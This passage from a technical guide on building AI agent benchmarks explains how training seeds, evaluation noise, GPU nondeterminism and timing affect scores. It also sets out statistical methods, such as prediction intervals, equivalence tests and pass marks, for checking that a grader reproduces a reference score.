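In the invented task the evaluation variance is practically zero. If the grader instead used a random part of the text each time, and this alone gave a standard deviation of 0.006, the score from one training run with one evaluation would have a standard deviation of √(0.010² + 0.006²) = 0.0117. Averaging four evaluations of the same model would reduce this to √(0.010² + 0.006² / 4) = 0.0104, but more evaluations could never bring it below the 0.010 that comes from training. The average score of four models, each trained separately and evaluated once, would have a standard error of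 0.0117 / 2 = 0.0058.

To measure the two parts, the builders train one fixed solution with several seeds and evaluate each trained model *m* times. The spread among evaluations of the same model gives the evaluation variance. They average the evaluations for each model and calculate the variance of these averages. That variance still includes the evaluation variance divided by *m*, so they subtract this amount to get the between-seed variance.

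Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, ran this experiment on an image generator, training it with 25 different seeds and generating ten separate sets of images from each trained model. FID measures how much a set of generated images differs from real ones, so lower is better. The average FID was 34.74. The standard deviation was 0.137 between sets from the same model and 0.438 between the models' averages. Subtracting the variance that image sampling adds to those averages, 0.137² / 10, from 0.438² lowers the second standard deviation only to 0.436.

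Researchers often generate several sets of images from one model and report the spread as an error bar. With ten sets, the standard error here would be 0.137 / √10, or 0.04, about a tenth of the standard deviation across training runs.

### Why recent measurements disagree

For Dufour and colleagues, training was clearly the larger source of noise. Other studies from 2026 give different answers.

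Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a Qwen model with 36 billion parameters three times, changing only the seed, and tested each version with greedy decoding on 1,000 Greek questions. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect they had measured from better data or a different recipe, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

They estimate the error from the choice of questions at ±3.4 points and call the training variation roughly twice as large, apparently by comparing 3.4 with the full range of 7.7. If 3.4 is a 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7, and the seeds' standard deviation of 4.4 is about two and a half times that. However, three runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The low score also looks more like an occasional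 failure than ordinary noise, because 41% of the answers in that run lacked the required final line, compared with 10% and 3% in the others.

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) had many more runs. In its task, a small network must find and pick up a red ball within 32 steps in XLand-MiniGrid, a simulated grid world. Reveron-Fonseca trained networks with and without memory, using 30 seeds for each type, and tested every network on 64 maps. The networks choose their moves partly at random, so Reveron-Fonseca tested each one three more times with new random choices.

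For the network with memory, the variance between repeated attempts at the same map averaged 0.0778, which falls to 0.0778/64 = 0.0012 when the success rate is averaged over 64 maps. The final success rate had a standard deviation of 8.7 points between seeds, or a variance of 0.087² = 0.0076. Evaluation noise therefore made up 16% of the variance between seeds for this network, and 37% for the network without memory. Most of the variance between seeds came from training.

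The result reversed when Reveron-Fonseca recorded only whether a network had learned the task, which required a success rate of at least 75% at two checkpoints in a row. Evaluation noise then made up an estimated 76% of the variance, and new random choices changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 networks with memory. If a network's true success rate is close to the threshold, a little luck can push it across. A task that records only whether a submission reached a target has the same weakness.

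Evaluation noise was also prominent in OpenThoughts-Agent, a project that trains models to carry out software tasks. For *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compared three reinforcement learning runs of a model with 8 billion parameters and evaluated one of the resulting models twice. The two evaluations differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks and by about 11 on one with 50 tasks. Across the three training runs, scores varied by 1.5 points on a benchmark with 500 tasks and by 2.7 to 5.3 on benchmarks with 50 to 127 tasks. The researchers conclude that most of the variation on individual benchmarks came from evaluation.

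This evidence is weaker than that from the XLand-MiniGrid study. The three runs stopped at different points or used different learning rates, so they weren't exact repeats, and only one model was evaluated twice. When Raoof and colleagues averaged over several benchmarks, the spread between runs was slightly larger than the evaluation noise.

The number of test items explains part of the disagreement. At 20% accuracy, a single evaluation on 50 tasks has a standard error of 5.7 points, which can hide a large difference between training runs. At 76% accuracy on 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.4 points. Dufour and colleagues scored sets of 50,000 images, so their evaluation noise was small.

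Training methods also differ in how stable they are. The three OpenThoughts-Agent runs began from the same fine-tuned model and gave similar results, whereas one of the three Greek runs partly failed. Two other studies of language models trained on mathematics show how much stability varies. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), three seeds scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on the same test, while generating new answers from a single trained model typically moved the score by about 0.6 points. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 points across three training runs and 0.2 to 1.2 points across repeated evaluations.

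The studies also differ in what they compare training noise with. Kirouane and Petrocheilos compare it with the error from choosing other questions, while Raoof and colleagues look at new attempts at the same tasks. Jordan showed that part of what looks like training noise comes from the limited test set. A builder can't take a noise estimate from any of these studies and has to measure the noise on the task itself, with the score the task will use.

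### Fixing the seed

Fixing the seed makes every run give the same score, at least on the same hardware and software. Reveron-Fonseca trained six networks a second time with their original seeds, and the final weights matched exactly. A fixed seed is useful for debugging, because if the score changes, something in the code or the environment must have changed.

But a repeatable score is still only one draw from the scores that different seeds would give. If Kirouane and Petrocheilos had fixed their seed at 43, they would have got 68.7 every time and thought their method was much worse than it was. In the invented task, suppose the reference solution reaches 3.38 with a lucky seed, two standard deviations better than its average of 3.40. If the builders fix that seed and use 3.38 as the anchor, an equally good submission with average luck will score only (3.40 − 3.60) / (3.38 − 3.60) = 0.91.

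Giving two different solutions the same seed doesn't make chance affect their scores equally either. The script takes random numbers from the seed's list in order, so if an agent adds a layer to the model, the new layer's weights may use up numbers that would otherwise have shuffled the data, which changes every later random choice. The builders could give each random choice its own seed, but Summers and Dinneen found that changing one weight by the smallest possible amount produced nearly as much variation as changing all the seeds, and almost any edit to the training code is a bigger change than that.

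Reveron-Fonseca's results suggest that sharing seeds can do little to make the difference between two networks less noisy. Both networks used the same 30 seeds, so each seed gave one difference in score. The reported interval for the average difference implies that these differences had a standard deviation of about 12 points. With unrelated seeds, the standard deviation would have been almost the same, √(8.7² + 8.2²) = 12.0.

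Fixing the seed for sampled answers has the same limit. Wang calls it "brittle" because it works only while the model stays exactly the same. An agent that edits its script and retrains therefore gets a new random result, even if it keeps the same seed. Picard warned in 2021 that researchers who keep adjusting a model are unintentionally searching through seeds, and may credit an adjustment for an improvement that was due to luck.

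## Variation from hardware, numerical precision and timing

When the builders move the reference solution to another machine, the same script and seed usually produce a slightly different model. The new machine may add up the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. It may also run faster or slower, which matters in any task with a time limit.

### Why the order of addition matters

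Computers store each number with a limited number of digits, so they round after every addition. BF16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, can store 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and then adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and then adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer spacing, both orders give the same result for these numbers, although some other sums still differ in the last digit.

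A neural network computes huge numbers of sums, many with thousands of terms. A GPU computes them with kernels, small programs that divide one operation among many processor cores. Each core adds up part of a sum, and some kernels combine these partial sums in whatever order the cores finish, so the total can change between runs on the same GPU.

Kernels that add numbers in a varying order are rarer than many engineers assume, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. A language model that is only answering questions normally uses none, and multiplying the same two matrices repeatedly on one GPU gives exactly the same result. Training can use them, however. Many researchers write training code with the PyTorch library, whose fast kernels for attention (the operation that relates tokens to one another) add in a fixed order when the model computes its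 output. By default, the order can vary when the model computes how to adjust its weights, according to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026).

Even if each kernel adds numbers in a fixed order, the total can change when the software switches from one kernel to another. The fastest way to divide a sum depends on the GPU's cores and on the batch size (the number of inputs the GPU processes together), so libraries contain many kernels for the same operation. Some libraries time several candidates and keep the fastest. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran one such search on three NVIDIA GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100, in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. The search picked the same settings on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix sizes. Repeating it on a single GPU changed the choice for 1 of the 9, because the best candidates were almost equally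 fast. A new library version can also add kernels or change the rules for picking them.

### What deterministic settings fix

PyTorch has a setting that uses fixed-order kernels in place of those whose order varies, and stops the program with an error if an operation is known to have no fixed-order version. Another setting turns off the timing search for convolutions, an operation common in image models. With these settings and fixed seeds, a builder can often get exactly the same weights twice on one machine. But the first setting also has a milder mode that prints a warning instead of stopping the program. In that mode the fast attention kernels keep their variable order, so a builder who overlooks the warning may wrongly think the training is repeatable.

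Deterministic settings usually make programs slower. PyTorch's developers don't say by how much, but Thinking Machines Lab timed kernels that give the same answer at any batch size. A server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with its default kernels, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel.

Deterministic settings make a GPU add numbers in the same order on every run, but another GPU model may use a different order, so the results can still differ between models. For example, a GPU with more cores may split the same sum into more parts. NVIDIA's tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, also round differently from one generation to the next, and NVIDIA doesn't document how. Cooper and colleagues ran seven matrix multiplications through NVIDIA's standard kernels on three GPUs, and none gave identical results on all three.

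They then wrote kernels that avoid the tensor cores and do the arithmetic in an order that depends only on the size of the matrices, and all seven results matched to the last bit. These kernels cover only a language model's linear layers, which do most of its arithmetic, and Cooper and colleagues tested them on models answering questions, not on training. For ordinary training code, PyTorch's developers don't guarantee identical results on different platforms, or even across different releases on the same machine.

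### Early measurements on image classifiers

Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, trained a CIFAR-10 image classifier 50 times with one seed and 50 times with different seeds. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.020 with one seed and 0.027 with different seeds, a ratio of 74%. For the loss, the ratio was 87%. They concluded that the GPU causes most of the variation between runs.

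Their data support a weaker conclusion. Variances add, unlike standard deviations, and 74% of the standard deviation is only 55% (0.74²) of the variance. With 50 runs in each group, the true ratio of the standard deviations could also lie anywhere from about 0.56 to 0.98. The accuracy figures also look odd. Their standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points is about ten times what Summers and Dinneen found on the same images, yet the loss hardly varied, so the two sets of figures may have been swapped. Still, the main result fits Summers and Dinneen's finding that any one source of randomness is enough to make runs diverge, so fixing the seed removes little noise if the rounding still varies.

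In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, published the same year, Pham, Qian and colleagues trained another classifier 16 times with the same seeds, software and GPU. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 categories, ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%. This 2.9-point range suggests a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. It was the largest range they found among six networks, so the usual noise was smaller. They attribute the variation to data-loading processes that finish in a varying order, the timing search for kernels, and parallel additions. Of the 901 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 84% were unaware or unsure that such variation existed.

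### Language models on different hardware

Recent work has concentrated on language models that answer questions, so it is relevant to any grader that has the trained model write answers. Even with greedy decoding, which should give the same answer every time, a rounding difference can change which of two almost tied tokens the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then differ.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request about Richard Feynman to a Qwen model 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because the batch size varied with the number of requests the server was handling at once. With kernels that add in the same order at any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. A grader that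 uses a shared server can therefore give the same work a different score when the server's load changes.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on scores by running four models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, which combined two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation across the set-ups of 9.15 points in BF16 and zero in FP32. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32. This model reasons at length before it answers, so near-ties between candidate tokens have many chances to occur. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes much shorter answers, varied by only 1.7 points on AIME'24 in BF16.

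FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time that a model needs. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32. This uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged between set-ups.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) instead studied sampled answers in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, running the same models on five computing clusters with different GPUs. Even when averaged over several seeds, scores on AIME'24 differed by up to 8 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and up to 6 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B. They attribute these gaps to hardware and software.

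Chance could account for much of the difference, though. In their standardised tests, the DeepSeek model's score had a standard deviation of 6.3 points between seeds. If each cluster's score is an average over ten seeds, the number they recommend for AIME'24, its standard error is 6.3 / √10, or 2.0 points. Five such averages would typically span about 4.6 points even on identical machines, so a gap of 6 is weak evidence of a hardware effect. Comparing the 6.3 points with the result of Yuan and colleagues shows that, for this model, greedy decoding across different set-ups was at least as noisy as sampling with different seeds.

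Studies suggest that hardware often changes a model's text much more than its score. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), replacing only the attention kernels within one serving program changed the text on 39% to 55% of prompts. In *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), the same small model ran on two GPUs of the same generation. The output differed in about 58% of calls, but no accuracy differed by more than 0.010, and all nine rechecked conclusions stayed the same. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares NVIDIA's H200 with AMD's MI300X. The differences were similar to those between two servers of the same type, and smaller than those from changing the sampling temperature (how randomly the model picks its tokens).

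Changing the serving program can affect scores far more. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), six programs ran the same Llama model on 1,319 school mathematics problems with greedy decoding on an L40 GPU. Five gave accuracies between 83.6% and 84.8%, while the sixth, Ollama, gave 73.3%. Rounding is unlikely to explain a gap of more than ten points when the other five agree so closely. A more likely cause is a different default setting, which the builders could find and correct.

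Software can also cause differences that look like hardware effects. The standard prompt format for Llama 3.2 includes the current date. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests that continued past midnight, the prompts on some GPUs had one date and those on others had the next, and up to 37.6% of the prompts gave different outputs for that reason alone. They fixed the date in all the experiments they reported.

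These problems mostly don't affect grading in the invented task, because the grader averages the model's probabilities over a long text and never picks a token. They can affect a task like AutoLab's grpo_multisource more, since its score comes from written answers to 100 problems. Its builders can at least keep the grader's GPU model, serving program, batch size and prompt constant.

### When speed is the score

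In a task scored by running time, anything that slows the machine affects the score directly. A GPU lowers its clock rate when it gets too hot or reaches its power limit. A new driver can change how quickly the GPU starts each kernel, and other jobs on a shared machine compete for its processor, memory and disk.

MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* is an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. Submitters average repeated runs, but MLCommons estimates that the results still vary by very roughly ±2.5% for imaging tasks and ±5% for the others. Part of this variation arises because randomness in training changes how many steps a run needs to reach the target quality.

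*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) documents the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The measured time of a record depends on the contest's rules and software. The 21st record, set in January 2025, was 2.933 minutes. The organisers later timed the same record again and got 2.997 minutes, and in May they got 3.014.

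A change of rules explains the first increase. The organisers had not timed the first ten training steps, so that the kernels could warm up. They moved the warm-up to a separate phase with dummy data and began timing all the real steps, which added 0.85 seconds. They also banned a compiler setting that made the program faster but took about 25 minutes to prepare it. The ban added about 3 seconds. Together the changes added about 3.85 seconds, or 0.064 minutes, which matches the increase from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes.

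The organisers made the second re-timing with the latest version of PyTorch, and the time rose by another second. They also changed some constants used to round the model's output layer to 8 bits, so the re-timing didn't isolate the effect of the new version. According to *Modded-NanoGPT*, the new constants probably explain why the next four records reached an average loss of about 3.281, slightly above the target. Nobody had tested these records' losses, because the contest doesn't require it when a submission changes only the implementation.

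Without the re-timing, the next record would have looked like a slowdown. It took 2.990 minutes, longer than the original 2.933 but 1.4 seconds less than the 3.014 that the old code took under the same conditions. Software upgrades can also make code faster. The only change in the 25th record was a PyTorch upgrade, which cut the time from 2.966 to 2.896 minutes.

The effect of a timing error also depends on the scale. On AutoLab's logarithmic scale, with a starting time of 100 seconds and a reference time of 10, a 5% error (measuring 10.5 seconds instead of 10) lowers the score only from 0.50 to 0.49. In the speedrun, a 5% error would be about 9 seconds, more than the combined gain of the four records after the re-timing.

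### When time is the budget

Under a time limit, machine speed can affect the score even if the score is a loss or an accuracy, because a slower machine completes fewer training steps. Suppose that in the invented task, each extra 1% of training near the end of the hour lowers the loss by 0.001. A machine that is 5% slower would then finish with a loss 0.005 higher, which equals the standard deviation between machines assumed earlier. By the same estimate, a deterministic setting that slows training by 10% would raise the loss by 0.010, as much as a typical change of seed.

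The damage can be greater if the script schedules its learning rate by step count. Many scripts lower the learning rate gradually towards the end, and much of the improvement in loss comes in that last phase. If a slow machine runs out of time before the learning rate has come down, the final loss will be worse than the number of missing steps would suggest. A script can avoid this by setting the learning rate according to elapsed time.

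Start-up time also uses part of the time limit. In the speedrun, compiling the program adds about seven minutes the first time it runs on a machine, and these minutes are excluded from the contest's timing. In a one-hour task, they would take up about 12% of the limit. The task's builders may never notice the delay, because their machine keeps the compiled program from earlier runs, while an agent starts in a fresh container and has to compile it again.

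The variation can be far larger than a few percent. When Pham and colleagues repeatedly trained networks with fixed seeds on the same hardware, one network took between 2,986 and 7,324 seconds to finish learning. With a one-hour limit, its fastest run would have finished about ten minutes early, and its slowest would have been about halfway through.

### More seeds or more machines

Builders who want an accurate average for the reference solution can use more seeds, more machines, or both. If the machine effect is the same for every run on a given machine, and each machine does the same number of runs, then

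standard error = √(machine variance / number of machines + seed variance / number of runs)

In the invented task, the standard deviation is 0.005 between machines and 0.010 between seeds. Running five seeds on one machine gives a standard error of √(0.005² + 0.010² / 5), or 0.0067. The table compares this plan with two others. Its last column shows the standard error the builders would calculate from the spread of their own runs alone.

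| Plan | GPU-hours | Actual standard error | Standard error estimated from the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seeds on 1 machine | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0045 |
| 100 seeds on 1 machine | 100 | 0.0051 | 0.0010 |
| 5 seeds on 5 machines | 5 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |

Five runs on five machines give a slightly smaller standard error than 100 runs on one machine, and use a twentieth of the compute. No number of seeds on a single machine can bring the standard error below 0.005, because all the runs share that machine's effect. The standard error estimated from the spread of the 100 runs is also about five times too small, because the spread doesn't include any shift they all share.

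The builders should therefore give each run its own machine where they can. This works when the machines are meant to be identical, because their differences in speed are then more or less random, but not when they have different GPU models. If an H100 trains twice as fast as an A100, averaging runs from both gives a reference score that fits neither, and an agent on an A100 would have to match a score achieved partly on faster hardware.

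### Comparing the remedies

Builders can pin the hardware and software by requiring the same GPU model, driver and package versions for every run. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend this and published their software as a container that others can run on rented A100s. Pinning removes the large differences between GPU models and library versions, but individual machines still vary in speed. A container doesn't include the GPU driver, so builders have to check that separately. The pinned GPU may also be hard to rent after a few years.

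Another remedy is to limit training steps instead of time. The AI company Prime Intellect had two AI agents work on a version of the speedrun where the aim is to reach the target loss in the fewest steps. The agents made about 10,000 runs, and the best run, by Claude Opus, needed 2,930 steps against a human record of 2,990. A timing error of a few percent could easily hide a 2% improvement, but a slow machine doesn't change the number of steps. Rounding and seeds still affect the loss after a given number of steps.

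Under a step limit, an agent could get a better loss by using a larger model or processing more text in each step, which takes much more computing power. Prime Intellect's version prevents this by letting agents change only the optimizer, the schedules, the initial weights and some other training settings. In the invented task, part of the reference solution's gain comes from using the GPU more efficiently, which would not improve its score under a step limit. The limit therefore suits tasks about learning methods better than tasks about fast training.

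If speed is part of what the task tests, the builders can rerun the baseline alongside each submission, on the same machine with the same software. Anything that slows both equally cancels when they compare the two. For the invented task, suppose the builders train a submission and the reference solution with five seeds each. If each solution runs on its own machine, the difference between their average losses has a standard error of √2 × 0.0067, or 0.0095. If both run on the same machine, the machine effect cancels and the standard error falls to √(2 × 0.010² / 5), or 0.0063.

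Rerunning the baseline for every submission roughly doubles the compute needed for grading. The comparison also works only if the machine affects both solutions in the same way. A busy processor may slow a script that prepares its data during training but hardly affect one that loaded everything into GPU memory at the start. The builders can check for this by repeating the comparison on a second machine and seeing whether the difference between the two solutions stays about the same.

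## Checking that the grader reproduces the reference score

The builders of the invented task have recorded an average loss of 3.40 for the reference solution, and every agent's anchored score will depend on this number. Before release, they need to confirm that the grader reproduces it. If it doesn't, the cause could be the grader, the training environment, a wrong anchor or chance, and they can't tell which from one rerun from scratch. They can separate these causes by checking the parts in order, starting with the least random.

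### From saved outputs to a fresh run

First, the builders regrade a trained model saved from one of the reference solution's earlier runs. Nothing is trained in this step, so seeds and machine speed don't affect the loss. If the grader is deterministic, as in the invented task, the loss should match the one recorded for that run exactly on the same hardware and software, and to several decimal places elsewhere. Suppose it is 0.003 higher. This shows that something in the grading has changed. For example, the grader might now skip the last, incomplete batch of text. The builders would not have noticed such a small difference if they had retrained the model, because the loss of a single run has a standard deviation of 0.0112.

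Some graders are random, so they can give the same model different scores. Suppose the grader picked a new part of the text each time, and its scores for one model had a standard deviation of 0.006. The difference between two scores would then have a standard deviation of √2 × 0.006, or about 0.0085, and the builders could accept a difference of up to two standard deviations, or about 0.017.

An exact match with the reference score shows only that the grader hasn't changed. A grader that has always contained a mistake will reproduce the same wrong score, so the builders also need a score from an independent source. *NatureBench* graded outputs that the original researchers had released and compared the results with the scores in their papers. It also submitted the correct answers, which should get a nearly perfect score, and malformed files, which should produce an error instead of a score.

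The builders can work out one score for the invented task in advance, even though no submission can be perfect. A model that gives every token the same probability has a loss equal to the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that is 10.82, and any other result means that the grader calculates the loss wrongly.

Next, the builders retrain the reference solution in a fresh container and grade the new model. They have already tested the grader, so if the new loss is far from 3.40, they should look for a fault in the training. A package may have changed, a data file may be missing, or the recorded score may have come from a lucky seed.

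The builders then grade the starting solution, which should have an anchored score near 0. If it scores 0.30, the lower anchor is wrong, perhaps because someone improved the starting code after measuring it. This step also catches a grader that returns an old stored result for every model. In some tasks, such as AutoLab's data_select_ifeval, an agent can submit something simpler than the starting solution, and the builders should grade that too.

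Finally, the builders grade several solutions whose ranking they already know. For the invented task, these could be the starting script stopped after half an hour (with an average loss of 3.70), the full starting script (3.60), the same script with a better learning rate (3.50) and the reference solution (3.40). The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.0112, or 0.016, so chance will almost never reverse two solutions that are 0.10 apart. If two solutions change places, the likely cause is a fault that affects only some solutions, such as a model format that the grader loads incorrectly. The half-hour run should get a negative anchored score, and a score of exactly 0 means that the grader is clipping scores.

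### How far a new run may fall from the recorded score

The retrained model won't have a loss of exactly 3.400, so the builders need to decide in advance how large a difference they will accept. They can calculate this from earlier runs with a prediction interval, a range in which one new run should fall with a stated probability. If *n* earlier runs have a standard deviation of *s*, and the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the interval is

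mean ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

The 1 under the square root stands for the noise in the new run, and the 1/*n* for the uncertainty in the mean of the earlier runs. The multiplier *t* comes from Student's t distribution because a few runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

Suppose the builders run the reference solution five times on five machines and get a mean of 3.400 and a standard deviation of 0.0112. For five runs and a probability of 95%, *t* is 2.776, so the interval for a new run is 3.400 ± 2.776 × 0.0112 × √1.2, or 3.366 to 3.434. A new score of 3.42 would be unremarkable, but 3.45 would be a reason to look for a fault.

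A common mistake is to use the confidence interval for the mean, which is 3.400 ± 2.776 × 0.0112 / √5, or 3.386 to 3.414. This is the range where the long-run average probably lies. It leaves out the noise in the new run, so about a third of good reruns would fall outside it.

The table shows how the prediction interval narrows with more runs, if their standard deviation stays at 0.0112.

| Earlier runs | *t* | Accepted difference in loss | Accepted difference in anchored score |
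|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | ±0.174 | ±0.87 |
| 3 | 4.30 | ±0.056 | ±0.28 |
| 5 | 2.78 | ±0.034 | ±0.17 |
| 10 | 2.26 | ±0.027 | ±0.13 |
| Very many | 1.96 | ±0.022 | ±0.11 |

Two runs are almost useless, because the interval would nearly reach the starting solution's score. Going from three runs to five helps a lot, but going beyond ten helps little, because the new run's own noise remains.

Even when nothing is wrong, one rerun in 20 will fall outside a 95% interval. On a benchmark with 36 tasks, like AutoLab, about two reruns should be false alarms of this kind. The builders can run those tasks again before searching for a bug.

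The 270 tasks in *CORE-Bench* involve running the code behind 90 published papers and answering questions about the output, such as a model's test accuracy. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) ran each paper's code three times themselves, and their grader marks an answer correct if it falls within the 95% prediction interval from those runs. An agent must answer every question in a task correctly to get credit.

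Only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary between runs, partly because Siegel and colleagues left out papers whose results varied a lot. On those 17, an interval from three runs extends about five standard deviations to each side, so clearly wrong answers can fall inside it. An agent that runs all the code correctly should still miss 0.05 × 17, or nearly one, of these questions by chance on average.

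Answers that didn't vary caused the larger problem. If three runs give exactly the same number, *s* is zero and the interval has no width. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported in December 2025 that the grader had been rejecting correct answers over tiny rounding differences. This fault and some ambiguous questions affected eight tasks. The benchmark's team removed a ninth task because its code needed a dataset that was no longer online. With these corrections, the score of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 78% to 95%.

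The faults had attracted little attention while the best agents solved only about 20% of the tasks, so builders who wait for agents to expose such faults may wait a long time. A fourth run of the paper's code on a different machine might have revealed the rounding problem before release. Builders can prevent this problem by setting a minimum width for the interval, large enough to cover rounding. In the invented task, builders who fix the seed and run the reference solution three times on one machine may likewise get 3.40 each time, and then reject a good run that scores 3.41 on another machine.

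### Testing for agreement

A prediction interval can catch a large fault but may miss a smaller one. If a bug raises the loss by 0.02, a tenth of the distance between the anchors, a single rerun will usually still fall between 3.366 and 3.434. To detect the bug, the builders have to compare the average of several new runs with the average of several old ones.

If the builders find no significant difference between the old and new scores, that doesn't show that the scores agree. An ordinary significance test only checks whether the data rule out a difference of zero, and a few noisy runs may not rule it out even when the scores really differ. With two old and two new runs and a standard deviation of 0.0112, the difference has to exceed 0.048 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The test would miss a bug that raised the loss by 0.03 about two times in three. With fewer runs, the builders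 would be more likely to miss a real difference and wrongly conclude that they had reproduced the score.

An equivalence test makes the builders show that any difference is small. They first choose the largest difference they are willing to ignore, say 0.02 in loss, or 0.1 on the anchored scale. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the two averages. If the whole interval lies between −0.02 and 0.02, they can conclude that the scores agree to within 0.02. (The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two tests, one in each direction, each with a 5% chance of error.)

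Suppose a second person runs the reference solution five times on five other machines and gets an average of 3.406 with the same standard deviation. The difference is 0.006, and its standard error is 0.0112 × √(1/5 + 1/5), or 0.0071. The *t* value for ten runs in two groups is 1.86, so the interval is 0.006 ± 0.013, or −0.007 to 0.019, and the test succeeds. If the new average were 3.410, the interval would run from −0.003 to 0.023. The difference would not be significant, but the builders would need more runs before they could claim agreement.

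With two runs on each side, the interval would extend 0.033 in both directions, so the test could never succeed. When there is no real difference, the test succeeds about two-thirds of the time with five runs on each side and about 97% of the time with ten. Ten runs on each side take 20 GPU-hours for the invented task, which is manageable, but would take 3,840 for a task that trains for a day on eight GPUs. The builders of such a task may have to accept a wider margin or rely on the first step, comparing saved outputs, which takes almost no compute.

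### Setting a pass mark

Some tasks record only whether a submission succeeded, and many benchmarks also count how often agents matched the reference. If the invented task used the obvious pass mark, the reference solution's average loss of 3.400, the reference solution would fail about half the time, because about half of its runs have a higher loss than that.

If single runs follow a bell curve with a mean of 3.400 and a standard deviation of 0.0112, 95% of them have a loss below 3.400 + 1.645 × 0.0112, or 3.418, so the reference solution passes about 95% of the time with that pass mark. This assumes that the builders know the mean and standard deviation well. If they have only the five runs, they should use the one-sided version of the prediction interval, which gives 3.426.

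Slightly weaker solutions can also pass under the more lenient mark. A pass mark of 3.418 corresponds to an anchored score of 0.91, and a solution whose average loss is exactly 3.418 will pass half the time. To distinguish such a solution from the reference, the builders could have the grader run each submitted script four times, on four machines, and average the results. The standard deviation of the average would be 0.0056, so the pass mark could drop to 3.409, and the weaker solution would pass only about 5% of the time. However, grading would then take four hours of training per submission.

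MLPerf Training, which measures how long it takes to train a model to a set quality, has a stricter requirement. Under the rules in MLCommons' *Contributing*, the builders of a new benchmark test the proposed quality target with roughly 10 to 100 seeds, and every run must reach it. If 5% of runs failed in the long term, ten trial runs would still all succeed 60% of the time. Ten successes out of ten rule out a failure rate above 26% with 95% confidence, and 100 out of 100 rule out a rate above 3%.

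The target also affects how much the training time varies. MLCommons advises builders to plot accuracy against training steps and choose a target just after the bend, where improvement slows. Further along, the curve is so flat that a small difference in accuracy means a large difference in time. In the invented task, each extra 1% of training near the end of the hour lowers the loss by 0.001, so a standard deviation of 0.0112 in loss corresponds to one of about 11% in the time needed to reach a fixed loss. At an earlier point, where 1% more training lowers the loss by 0.004, the same noise would change the time by only about 3%.

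Once MLCommons has a target, it measures how much training the reference needs to reach it at different batch sizes. These measurements are called reference convergence points. Builders measure at least three batch sizes and use at least twice as many seeds as a submitter must run. Most benchmarks require ten runs from a submitter, so the reference gets at least 20. For a benchmark that trains Llama 3.1 8B, the reference needs about 162,000 training samples at the smallest batch size, with a standard deviation of 4,500, or 3%. For a benchmark that fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the standard deviation is as high as 10%.

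One of the published standard deviations is zero, but as in CORE-Bench, that doesn't mean there is no noise. On RetinaNet, an object-detection benchmark, every run at a batch size of 256 took four epochs. At a batch size of 320, the mean was 4.15 epochs and the standard deviation 0.366, which is what 17 runs of four epochs and three of five would give. The runs evidently stop only at whole epochs, so smaller differences don't show.

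Submitters on the Llama 3.1 8B benchmark may change the batch size, the learning rate and the length of the warm-up, but MLCommons requires their training to match the reference convergence points. If a submission needs fewer epochs than the reference, its time may be adjusted as though it had needed the expected number, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. This stops submitters from gaining through a lucky seed or a changed training method, so the results compare the speed of the systems.

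A bad reference point can therefore penalise honest submissions. MLCommons' checking program is supposed to discard a point if the reference needed more training there than the neighbouring batch sizes would suggest. According to a bug report to MLCommons, the program fails to recheck the previous point after discarding one, so some bad points remain. A normal submission with a similar batch size then looks suspiciously fast, and the program may reject it or adjust its time.

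### Re-measuring the anchors

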